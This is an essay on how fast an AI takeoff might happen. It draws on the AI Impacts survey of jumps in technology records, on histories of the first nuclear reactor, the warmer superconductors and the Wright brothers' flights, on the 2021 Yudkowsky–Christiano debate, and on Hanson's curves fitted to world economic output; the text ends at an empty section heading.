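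Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) reports that Hinton now calls this "way early". Computers did learn to read many scans, but hospitals did more readings because they were cheaper, and radiologists turned out to do much other work. Hinton had inferred a turning point for the whole profession from progress at one task.

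### What silence and alarm are worth

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania grants that people who expected AI to improve very fast have been right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but a weak one to the claim that an intelligence explosion has begun, because even forecasters who expected fast AI progress mostly didn't expect those effects yet.

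The State Department cables give a rough idea of how much the lack of an alarm should lower the odds of an important event. In the 1979 test, the odds that historians had chosen a given cable were about 1 to 1,900. Those odds fell by only about a tenth if the score didn't flag the cable and rose about 43-fold if it did, yet historians had still chosen only one in 45 of the flagged cables. The exact numbers depend on where the team set the cutoff, and AI research differs from diplomacy. But wherever important events are rare and look ordinary at first, the lack of an alarm will be weak evidence that nothing important is happening, and most alarms will be false, though they may still be worth investigating.

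The fact that nobody has noticed a change is stronger evidence against it once the change should have had large effects. A takeoff that finished last month would be very hard to miss, but one still under way could be easy to miss until shortly before the end. If the share of AI R&D done by AI doubled every day, it would be under 1% a week before it reached 100%. With yearly doubling, it would be under 1% seven years before.

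The calm today does not show that a transition is under way, because people also notice nothing when nothing is happening. Some people infer that it does, since contemporaries overlooked earlier transitions. Eighteen months of forecasts that were too low also don't show that AI has begun to drive its own progress. The same forecasters would have guessed too low under steady exponential growth, and the faster trend since 2024 could have come from more spending and computing power.

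Raising every forecast to correct for the bias works only while growth stays exponential. In the Swiss experiment's imaginary country, another 30 days of doubling every three days would raise total infections from a million to a billion, more than the population of any real country except India and China.

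## How often technology records jump: a survey of 38 trends

A forecast that extends a past trend will be badly wrong if the next advance is far above that trend. AI Impacts, which researches how AI may develop, spent several years looking for such advances in the history of technology to learn how likely a sudden leap in AI is. It published the figures in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses what they might mean.

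### How the survey measured a jump

The researchers first gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises (AI Impacts, 2019). They then chose quantities they could find data for, such as the height of the tallest structure or the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day. This gave them 38 trends in 21 areas.

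For each new record in a trend, a researcher judged whether the earlier records looked more like a straight line or an exponential curve, and how far back the current trend went. The average rate of progress over that period gave the expected pace. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and the expected pace was two units a year. A new record of 800 is a gain of 200 units, or 100 years' progress. Five years have passed since the last record, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses percentage growth.

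The method subtracts the years that have passed, so a record that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once does not count as a jump. The researchers called a jump moderate if it was worth at least ten years and large if at least a hundred. They called it robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new record plainly broke with it.

### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

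In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Until then ships had held the transatlantic speed record, and passenger lines had competed for decades to break it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) gives the plane's average speed as 106 knots, about four times that of the fastest liner, and counts this as a jump of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

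Three speeds give a rough estimate of the jump. The steamship record rose from about 14 knots in 1858 to 26 knots in 1909, or a little under a quarter of a knot a year. At that pace, going from 26 to 106 knots would have taken about 340 years. It took ten, so the jump was equivalent to about 330 years of progress at the earlier pace. AI Impacts got a slightly higher figure from the full series of records.

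Planes had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. To compete for the Atlantic record, a plane had to fly at least 1,600 miles without stopping. Speed and range both improved for sixteen years, but the gains in speed didn't affect the record until planes could fly far enough, and then all those gains counted at once. Grace estimates that if the first plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

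This is another threshold, like the overflowing water tank, and somebody watching the right trends could have predicted it. The same is true of the first intercontinental missile, in 1957. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, many times faster than any plane of the time. Rockets were gaining speed faster than planes were, so the record was bound to jump once a rocket could go that far.

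### What the survey found

The survey found 63 events that produced jumps of at least ten years. Ten of them were both large and robust, and five were moderate and robust. The other 48 departed from trends that were too noisy or too sparse for the departure to be remarkable. These are the ten:

| Advance | Record | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
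| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
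| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any given year, but the jumps were so big that they made up about 14% of a trend's total progress, on average. An earlier page, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, had called jumps of even ten years rare. Grace writes that the survey made them look more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

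The yearly rate is the better guide to whether a record will jump next year. But a takeoff might pack more progress into a few months than AI had made in decades, and calendar years would then be a poor measure of how many chances there were for a jump. The share of progress, 14%, would be more relevant, though it has all the weaknesses of the sample.

Jumps were most frequent in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are desirable qualities, such as a ship's size, that are not the main point of the product. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting doubtful ones, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. One possible reason is that people work less steadily on features. Shipping lines that wanted the Atlantic record improved it by small amounts for decades, whereas someone who decides to build an enormous ship can make it much larger than any before. If so, that is a reason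 to expect fewer jumps in AI's main abilities, on which thousands of researchers now work full time, but AI Impacts calls its evidence for this explanation weak.

### Jumps and lasting changes of pace

Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Only 20 trends had any jump, so at most six of the 23 without such a change had one. The airspeed record is typical. In 1956 a British research plane, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record 19 years ahead of the trend, and the yearly gain rose from 16 to 129 miles an hour. Grace concludes that a jump may be a warning of more fast progress to come, but describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

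Some of the link probably comes from sparse records, because a faster trend can look like a jump when few data points are known. If a record had risen by one unit a year for centuries and then sped up to 30 units a year, and the next known record came five years later, the method would report a jump of 145 years. The survey therefore probably overstates how often jumps and faster trends occur together.

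Progress can also stop after a jump. The Egyptians went from a 62.5-metre pyramid to a 146.5-metre one in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### Famous inventions with no clear jump

Several inventions remembered as revolutionary show little or no clear jump in the survey. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the data are poor and two obscure earlier gins seem to have been bigger advances. American cotton production was growing just as fast before Whitney's machine as after it. Penicillin caused no visible sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly. An earlier drug worked about as well for patients who took it, though it was much more unpleasant.

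Printing is a less clear case. Books became much cheaper after the printing press arrived, but they had also done so not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. The number of books produced per century grew so unevenly that its jump around that time was not much larger than others. The lasting change was faster growth, as the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43.

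The survey covered two measures of AI. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that even a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers into the field, was only a few years ahead of the trend in the contest's earlier results, but those results covered just two years, which is hardly enough to establish a trend.

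An invention can therefore change history without making any record jump. Sometimes the researchers may have measured the wrong thing. Penicillin's main advantage over the earlier drug was that patients could tolerate it, and nobody has good figures for that.

### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

The *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. Nobody has a full record of the world's largest ships over time, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. This is a reasonable substitute because, three years earlier, the world's largest ship was only slightly bigger than the largest warship. If warships grew exponentially, the *Great Eastern* arrived 416 years early by tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years early by weight.

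But warship tonnage was growing faster than exponentially, and one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls along a nearly straight line. If the line continues, it reaches zero in about 1869, when tonnage becomes infinite. The *Great Eastern* was only about 11 to 13 years ahead of this curve. No ship built at the time could have been much further ahead, however large, because the curve reaches every size within the next 11 years.

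Neither curve is satisfactory. The navy's own ships were repeatedly ahead of the exponential one, and the accelerating one led to an impossible prediction. No ship was longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere used this wait to put the jump at 41 years. The ship was therefore 11, 41 or 416 years ahead of its time, depending on the method.

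Sempere found the same problem with the record for the fastest trip around the world. The jump in 1870, when travellers could use passenger ships and trains, was worth 740 years if each day saved counts the same, and 1,986 years if each halving of the time counts the same. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was worth one year by the first measure and 27.5 by the second. The first measure would eventually predict negative journey times.

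The choice of curve matters a great deal for AI, because an intelligence explosion would follow an accelerating curve. If AI progress were already accelerating and researchers fitted an accelerating curve to it, even a takeoff lasting weeks might not count as a jump.

### Selection, and an estimate from a different sample

The researchers picked trends that they or other people suspected of jumping, so the 32% figure doesn't apply to technology in general. They describe it as a loose upper bound for similar trends, though they looked at some trends only for limited periods and could have missed jumps.

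Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. Sempere guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four in 50, or 8%. Excluding printing, the big jumps came an average of 88 years after 1750 or after work on the technology began, whichever was later. This suggests that a technology that jumps at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so each year, and that one chosen at random has about a 0.1% chance. The second figure matches AI Impacts' average, though this may be partly luck.

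Critics have raised several objections to this estimate:

- Sempere relied on personal judgment rather than data, and some of the judgments are doubtful. The list credits transistors with a big jump because of a new type invented in 1959, but the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing at nearly the same rate.
- Some entries, such as robotics, are whole fields, which have many more chances to jump than a single product. Sempere checked this and found big jumps equally common among broad and narrow entries, although the sample is small.
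- A jump at some point in a technology's history is much more likely than a jump at one particular point. What matters for takeoff is whether AI jumps at around human level, and 24% is far too high for that unless there is a special reason to expect a jump there.

The last objection is the most important. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a jump within a given five-year period is only about 0.5%. Sempere thought AI was more likely to jump than the average technology. He guessed a 30% chance that it would ever make a large, robust jump and, if it did, a chance of about 2% each year. He based that adjustment on his judgment about AI, so the historical sample does little to support it.

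Another sample suggests that small steps are normal. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, studied 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 years of data in total. A model in which performance stays level and then steps up predicted later performance better than smooth curves did, including the steady doubling of Moore's law. But a step in this model can be any size, so the study does not show that jumps equal to a century of progress are common. It also found that steps got smaller as the number of competing technologies grew.

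### From one record to a whole economy

The telegraph cables are the best test of what a jump does outside its own record, because an economist has measured the effect. The first cable, in 1858, needed about 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, and it failed within weeks. For a text of more than about 1,400 words, a ship would have been faster. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measured a message of 140 characters, for which the cable was an enormous improvement. The measure that multiplies the amount of information by the distance it travels rose without any jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020). (The page contains known errors, but AI Impacts thinks they probably don't affect this conclusion.)

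The second cable, which the *Great Eastern* laid in 1866 after years of failed attempts, was permanent. Operators were apparently sending telegrams within a day of the ship's arrival in port. News that had taken between 7 and 15 days to cross the ocean now took one. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) uses daily newspaper reports to calculate the benefit to the cotton trade between New York and Liverpool. Merchants no longer had to guess current prices across the ocean, and the gain was equal to about 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports, mostly from sending the right amount of cotton at the right time. That is a large benefit from a single invention, and later effects would add to it, but it is tiny beside a jump of 1,335 years. Communication between the continents changed from one day to the next without the economies on either side changing as suddenly.

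Ordinary travel took even longer to catch up with the record of 1919. Flying boats later carried small numbers of wealthy passengers, but regular airline service with planes that used runways began only in 1945, with 12 passengers on the first flight. Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* reports that 312,000 people crossed by air in 1950. Companies began to give up their ocean liners in the 1950s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. Airlines first needed better planes, runways and customers. The delay could be shorter for AI because software is much easier to copy than an airliner, but companies would still have to reorganise their work around it.

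A smooth record also offers little reassurance, because steady growth can have sudden effects. In an example from *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society at the same growth rate. People outside a field can also encounter its accumulated progress all at once, as hunter-gatherers did when the first farmers arrived.

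A jump's effect on the economy depends on how much work it improves. If an activity makes up 1% of an economy's costs and suddenly becomes ten times cheaper, the economy saves 0.9% of its costs. Most of the survey's trends concern a single kind of object or task, such as bridges or guns, so they provide little evidence about how often an advance improves most work at once. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would be such an advance and would also speed up AI research. None of the 38 trends measures a technology that does the research to improve itself.

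## Three fast changes followed day by day

AI Impacts dated most of its records by year, which is too coarse to show what happened from one day to the next around a jump. More detailed records exist for the first nuclear chain reaction, the discovery of high-temperature superconductors, and the Wright brothers' first flights. These episodes show what came before and after a quick step and how much of it people expected. None of them is a major transition, so they can't show that a whole transition has ever taken days.

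### Predicting the critical layer

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom gives off more neutrons, which can split further atoms. The multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons per neutron, determines whether the reaction dies out or grows. Some neutrons escape through the surface, and impurities absorb others. A larger pile loses a smaller share through its surface, so k rises with size.

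Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked lumps of uranium among graphite bricks, which slow neutrons. In an endless stack, k would have been between about 1.03 and 1.07, depending on the materials. Switching to a purer brand of graphite raised k by 0.7%. In the finished pile, k exceeded 1 by less than a tenth of that amount.

Uranium also gives off a few neutrons without being hit. While k is below 1, each of these starts a chain that dies out, and the average chain contains 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The total rises faster and faster as k approaches 1, but its inverse, 1 − k, falls steadily towards zero.

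*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) explains how the team used this to predict the critical size. They left indium foil near the centre of the pile each night and measured its radioactivity in the morning. Fermi then divided the square of the pile's radius by this reading, because a wider pile would have more neutrons at its centre anyway.

| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared divided by activity |
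|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

Activity nearly tripled over the last three layers in the table, and a graph of it would have looked like a sudden explosion. The last column falls much more evenly and reaches zero, the critical point, at about layer 56. A straight line through its values for layers 29 and 36 would have put the critical point at layer 49, while a line through the values for layers 51 and 54 puts it at layer 56. The early forecast was therefore too low, which was safer than being too high.

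The forecast from layer 36 was also close in time. The University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* reports that two 12-hour shifts began building on November 16, 1942, and had finished 57 layers by the evening of December 1. They were working on layers 27 to 29 on November 24, according to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*. At that pace of about four layers a day, the forecast would have been wrong by about two days.

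Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the pile from starting early. Herbert Anderson, the physicist who ran the night shift, told Voices of the Manhattan Project that once the last layer was in place, the pile would have gone critical without the strips. He had promised Fermi not to let that happen, according to an interview at the Nuclear Museum. So the pile was ready on the night of December 1, and December 2 is famous because Fermi chose that day for the test.

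### What changed when k passed 1

The next day, Fermi had the last rod pulled out in steps and predicted where the neutron level would settle after each one. Time reports that every prediction was right. Just before lunch, an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because someone had set its trigger too low. The reaction became self-sustaining at 3:25 p.m. (the official time is now 3:36), and Fermi stopped it at 3:53. The pile was producing about half a watt.

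Once k was above 1, the neutron level no longer settled but grew exponentially until someone pushed the rod back in. This growth could be very slow. With the rod one centimetre beyond the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to grow 2.7-fold. With all the cadmium out, Fermi reports that it doubled about every minute. (Another figure in the same report implies about 83 seconds, and Yudkowsky's account gives two minutes.)

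The growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came after a delay, when fragments of split atoms broke down further, as Yudkowsky explains. Without these delayed neutrons, k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could keep going only as fast as they arrived. Raising k by another 0.6% would have brought it to 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, and the intensity would then have doubled every tenth of a second. The safety rods took about two seconds to go in, enough time for 20 such doublings, or a million-fold increase.

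The neutron counts up to that point showed no sign of this second threshold. Fermi knew about it from the physics, and Yudkowsky points out that an experimenter who kept adding bricks to see what happened could have caused a disaster. Yudkowsky doesn't present the reactor as evidence about how AI will behave, and thinks nobody understands AI well enough to make such an exact forecast. But the example shows that a smooth, well-measured trend can be a poor guide to how fast change will be just beyond the measured range.

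### From fission to the bomb

The idea of a chain reaction was nine years old by then. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed talk of industrial atomic energy as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in a newspaper and, while crossing a London street, realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 but wrongly thought the element was beryllium. That year Fermi split uranium atoms in Rome without knowing it, and nobody understood the result for almost five years, according to the Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982).

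Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin on December 22, 1938, and for a few weeks news came almost every day. Niels Bohr brought word of the discovery to New York on January 16, 1939, Anderson writes in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*. On January 25 Anderson recorded in his notebook the first bursts of energy from fission seen in America. Bohr and Fermi discussed fission at a conference in Washington the next day, and physicists there rushed to call their laboratories. By January 30 a news agency was writing that the world was on the brink of atomic power. By April, groups in Paris and New York had shown that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons.

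Progress then depended on materials, money and factories. The New York group began measuring k in July 1941, but manufacturers could not supply much pure uranium metal until November 1942. Ten days after the pile's first test, Fermi ran it at 200 watts, but went no higher because of the radiation outside the building. A larger reactor started up in Tennessee in November 1943, and the first full-scale one in Washington State in September 1944. The United States tested a plutonium bomb on July 16, 1945, just over six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and destroyed Hiroshima with a uranium bomb on August 6.

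Over roughly the previous thousand years, explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times TNT's power per kilogram. Grace suggests several reasons for this jump. Fission was a new source of energy, and by the time scientists understood it, it was already worth a huge effort. The US government spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars developing the bomb. A bomb also needs a critical mass, and much less uranium than that won't produce a nuclear explosion.

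A graph of explosive power would have stayed flat until the morning of the test, although people inside the project could watch the stocks of uranium and plutonium grow. For most other people the change came in a day, on August 6, because the project had been kept secret from them.

### The race for warmer superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, mercury, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (K), or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. By 1973 the record was about 23 K, a gain of roughly 0.3 degrees a year. Physicists generally thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 K.

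Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, had spent more than two years testing oxides for superconductivity, though few people considered oxides promising. In early 1986 they found signs of it at around 30 K in a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. French chemists had already made a similar material but had not cooled it enough to find out whether it was a superconductor.

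| Date | What happened | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| September 1986 | A journal published Bednorz and Müller's paper, which drew little attention | about 30 K |
| Early December | A Tokyo group confirmed the result at a conference in Boston | about 30 K |
| Late December | Bell Labs replaced the barium with strontium | about 36 K |
| Late December | A Houston group put the original material under high pressure | about 52 K |
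| January 29, 1987 | A group in Alabama working with Houston tried yttrium instead of lanthanum | above 90 K |
| February 16 | Houston announced the record but kept the formula secret | above 90 K |
| Late February | A Beijing group announced a similar result and named the ingredients | above 90 K |
| March 18 | Physicists packed a New York hotel for a session that lasted until after 3 a.m. | |

Between late December and late January, the record at normal pressure rose by more than 50 degrees, nearly three times as much as in the 62 years before 1973. The rise was this fast partly because the experiments were cheap and quick. A laboratory with an ordinary furnace could mix powders, bake them and test the result within days, so each group could build on the latest rumour almost at once. The record kept rising for a while, to about 125 K by 1988, but did not jump on that scale again.

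Anyone who read the September paper and took it seriously had over four months' warning that something unusual was happening, but could not have known that yttrium would work so well. Grace notes that the first ceramic was surprising mainly because of the theory, since its temperature was not far above the trend. Grace also wonders whether a modest material came first for reasons other than luck. There may be many such materials, and people may remember one only if it was found before the better ones.

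The new record mattered because liquid nitrogen, at 77 K, is far cheaper than the liquid helium that older superconductors needed. In July 1987 President Reagan addressed a conference on commercial uses. But the ceramics were brittle and carried current poorly across the boundaries between their crystals, so manufacturers took many years to learn to make long, flexible tapes. In 2008 a 600-metre cable on Long Island became the first of its kind to carry power at the high voltages used for long-distance transmission. Most hospital scanners still use the older metal superconductors. People recognised the advance within weeks but greatly overestimated how soon it would affect everyday life.

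### The first flights and the years of disbelief

On December 17, 1903, at Kill Devil Hills in North Carolina, Orville Wright flew 120 feet in 12 seconds. The brothers made three more flights that morning, the last 852 feet long, before a gust of wind wrecked the plane. The next day, a Virginia newspaper wrongly reported that they had flown three miles.

The Wright brothers had been working on flight for more than four years. They had tested about 200 small wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel and made hundreds of glides. In 1902 one of their gliders travelled more than 600 feet, about five times as far as the first powered flight. They had not been confident of success, though. Wilbur later recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years. In October 1903 The New York Times suggested that it might take one to ten million years.

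The Wright brothers' longest flight in 1903 lasted 59 seconds. On October 5, 1905, Wilbur stayed up for 39 minutes and covered 24 miles over a field near Dayton, Ohio, so the record had doubled about every four months on average. Few people saw it happen. Most newspapers ignored the flights, the US Army turned the brothers down, and *Scientific American* published doubts about their claims in early 1906. This was partly the brothers' own doing, because they stopped flying until 1908 for fear that competitors would copy the plane.

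Opinion in Europe then changed almost overnight. On August 8, 1908, Wilbur flew for less than two minutes at a racecourse near Le Mans, and leading French aviators who had doubted the Wrights admitted being far behind them. The brothers had been able to fly much further for three years, so the sudden change was in what people believed.

Planes still had little practical effect. In August 1914 Britain sent about 60 to the war in France, mainly to observe the enemy. By the end of the war it had more than 20,000. Aircraft had started to matter on a large scale, but that had taken more than a decade and an enormous military effort.

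### What the Wright Flyer says about prototypes

In a series of online discussions in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano drew opposite lessons from the Wright Flyer. Yudkowsky saw it as something that just happened one day, when a machine flew after earlier ones had failed to. The brothers had built prototypes, but these were not planes that already flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed. Historians can fit the Flyer into a long story about travel, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone studying earlier vehicles could have used such a story to predict it. He thought a system that can do everything people can might arrive the same way, even if it was built from familiar parts.

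Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it was important. He thought few people worked on flight because the first planes would be worth so little, and that as a technology becomes valuable, more people work on it and progress becomes steadier. According to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who also took part, Yudkowsky thought AI's equivalent of the first flight was still to come, while Christiano thought it had already happened with early systems such as AlexNet and that AI was now in the long period of improvement that followed.

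The flight records support part of each view. Powered flight was new, but the first powered flight covered less distance than the 1902 glider had. Christiano expected smooth progress in measures that many people work hard to improve, such as the cost per mile of travel, which the Flyer did not improve. But a smooth trend in cost per mile would not have shown that flight had become possible.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, accepted that the first version of a technology is usually poor compared with later ones, but objected that it could still be extremely powerful. If an alien had told someone in 1800 that new physics would one day make it possible to build bombs that destroy cities, the best way to estimate the power of the first bomb would have been to study the physics. The history of steam engines and telescopes would hardly have helped. For AI, he thought the most relevant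 fact was what human intelligence had already achieved.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought history should at least provide a starting estimate. If one technology in twenty had an immediate, enormous effect, Shah would start with about a 5% chance that a new one would too, and adjust the figure as details emerged. Shah compared this to hearing that a stranger called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden at home, which is reasonable to doubt until you learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. New physics would be a reason to raise the estimate for a bomb, but Shah saw no equivalent for AI. The human brain did not seem fundamentally different from existing neural networks, so Shah saw human-level ability as just another point on the curve.

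The atomic bomb is the best counterexample to the rule that first versions have little effect. The United States used one in war three weeks after the first test. Christiano called it the most extreme case that seemed plausible as a model for AI, and pointed out that it still took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop. Yudkowsky replied that someone determined to find a smooth trend could make even nuclear weapons appear to fit one by measuring destruction per dollar across the whole industry.

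The bomb could be used at once because even the first one was far more powerful than anything it replaced, whereas the first plane was slower than a train and the first ceramic superconductors could not be made into useful wire. The delay depended on what the first working version could do, and on what else people had to build before they could use it. History alone therefore can't settle how long the delay would be for AI. Shah's approach is sensible when little else is known, but Bensinger is right that direct evidence about what a particular system can do should soon count for more.

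Christiano also applied this to the pace of takeoff, in his discussion with Yudkowsky. He argued that an AI able to improve itself to far beyond human ability in two hours would come years after one that needed two years. He guessed that the time needed might halve every year, in which case getting from two years to two hours would take about 13 years. The slower system would have finished long before then, so the two-hour takeoff would never happen. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would come first, but thought the gap might be less than two years. If it were only a few months, the faster system would overtake the slower one.

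## Growth curves fitted to human history

Christiano's case against a two-hour takeoff depends on a guess about how quickly progress speeds up. Some economists have tried to measure how growth has sped up over human history by fitting a curve to estimates of world output over thousands or millions of years. They then extend the curve into the future. One of these curves leads to an economy that doubles every week or two, although writers who cite history usually do so to argue that change will be gradual.

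### Output as a sequence of growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) treats history as a few growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at one roughly constant rate. It uses 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC, most of them compiled by the economic historian Brad DeLong. In the model, each mode grows exponentially from the start, but a new mode is too small to notice until it catches up with the old one.

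If total output were simply the sum of the modes, their growth rates would determine how abruptly one took over from another. Hanson wanted the data to determine this, and so combined the modes with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If x is the output of the old mode and y is the output of the new one, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is the sum of the two. When a is very large, the total is close to the larger of the two, so the economy switches almost instantly. As a falls towards zero, the switch takes longer. Hanson reads a high value of a as a sign that the new mode replaces the old, as when farmers and hunters competed for land. He reads a low value as a sign that the two help each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better tools to farms.

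The web version of May 2000 gives this fit:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152-fold | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144-fold | 0.094 |

The first row describes the size of the largest animal brains, not economic output. Hanson included it as the relevant growth before humans, but acknowledged that it isn't directly comparable.

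### A next doubling time of one to two weeks

If the next mode speeds growth up by as much as one of the earlier ones did, its doubling time will be 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, divided by that speed-up. Speed-ups of 152, 246 and 144 times give doubling times of about 15, 9 and 16 days, a range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every 16 days would grow by more than 4% a day, and people would almost certainly notice it change from one day to the next.

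Hanson became more cautious about whether this would happen. In the May version, he concludes that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In the finished December paper, Hanson (2000) writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear, with a doubling time of days rather than years. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes a passage from that paper with "could see" instead of "will likely see", and a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less".

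The narrow range depends heavily on the CES formula. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which has the same number of adjustable parameters and an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7% for the CES version. It needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years and no obvious interpretation, and it puts industry's doubling time at 15 years. The same extrapolation then gives:

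| Earlier speed-up | Size | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunting | 148-fold | about 5 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 267-fold | about 3 weeks |
| Farming to the extra mode | 15-fold | 1 year |
| Extra mode to industry | 3.9-fold | 4 years |

Hanson's first announcement of the work, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave a similarly wide range of doubling times, from one month to four years. As with the *Great Eastern*, two curves that fit the past about equally well give very different forecasts. Doubling every four years would be extraordinary growth for an economy, but a government could still respond in time, for example by passing a budget.

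### How long the switch itself would take

A short doubling time doesn't mean that the economy reaches it quickly. In the CES formula, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the weights are in the ratio xᵃ to yᵃ. For the new mode's weight to rise from 10% to 90%, that ratio has to change from 9:1 to 1:9, which is an 81-fold change. The old mode barely grows in the meantime, so each doubling of the new mode changes the ratio by a factor of 2ᵃ. The switch therefore takes log₂ 81 divided by a, or about 6.3/a doublings of the new mode. (The match with industry's 6.3 years is a coincidence.)

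| Switch | Power a | New doubling time | Time for the new mode's weight to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting to farming | 2.4 | 909 years | 2,400 years |
| Farming to industry | 0.094 | 6.3 years | 430 years |
| Next mode, if as gradual as industry | 0.094 | 16 days | 3 years |
| Next mode, if as sharp as farming | 2.4 | 16 days | 6 weeks |

In Hanson's example of a gradual transition, if the new mode first had a noticeable effect in 2041, it would raise that year's growth rate by only about 6%, for instance from 4% to a little over 4.2%. Yet within six years, the economy would be growing by a larger factor than it had over the previous two million years. A later Overcoming Bias post, *Flexible Law Wins*, gives a similar forecast of about five years for the shift.

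So even this forecast usually implies a transition lasting years. The transition would take less than a month only under the most extreme assumptions. With a doubling time of nine days and a switch as sharp as the one to farming, it would take about three and a half weeks. But the gradual version is still a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, because output would double within one year before it had ever doubled within four years.

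### What the world economy did after 2000

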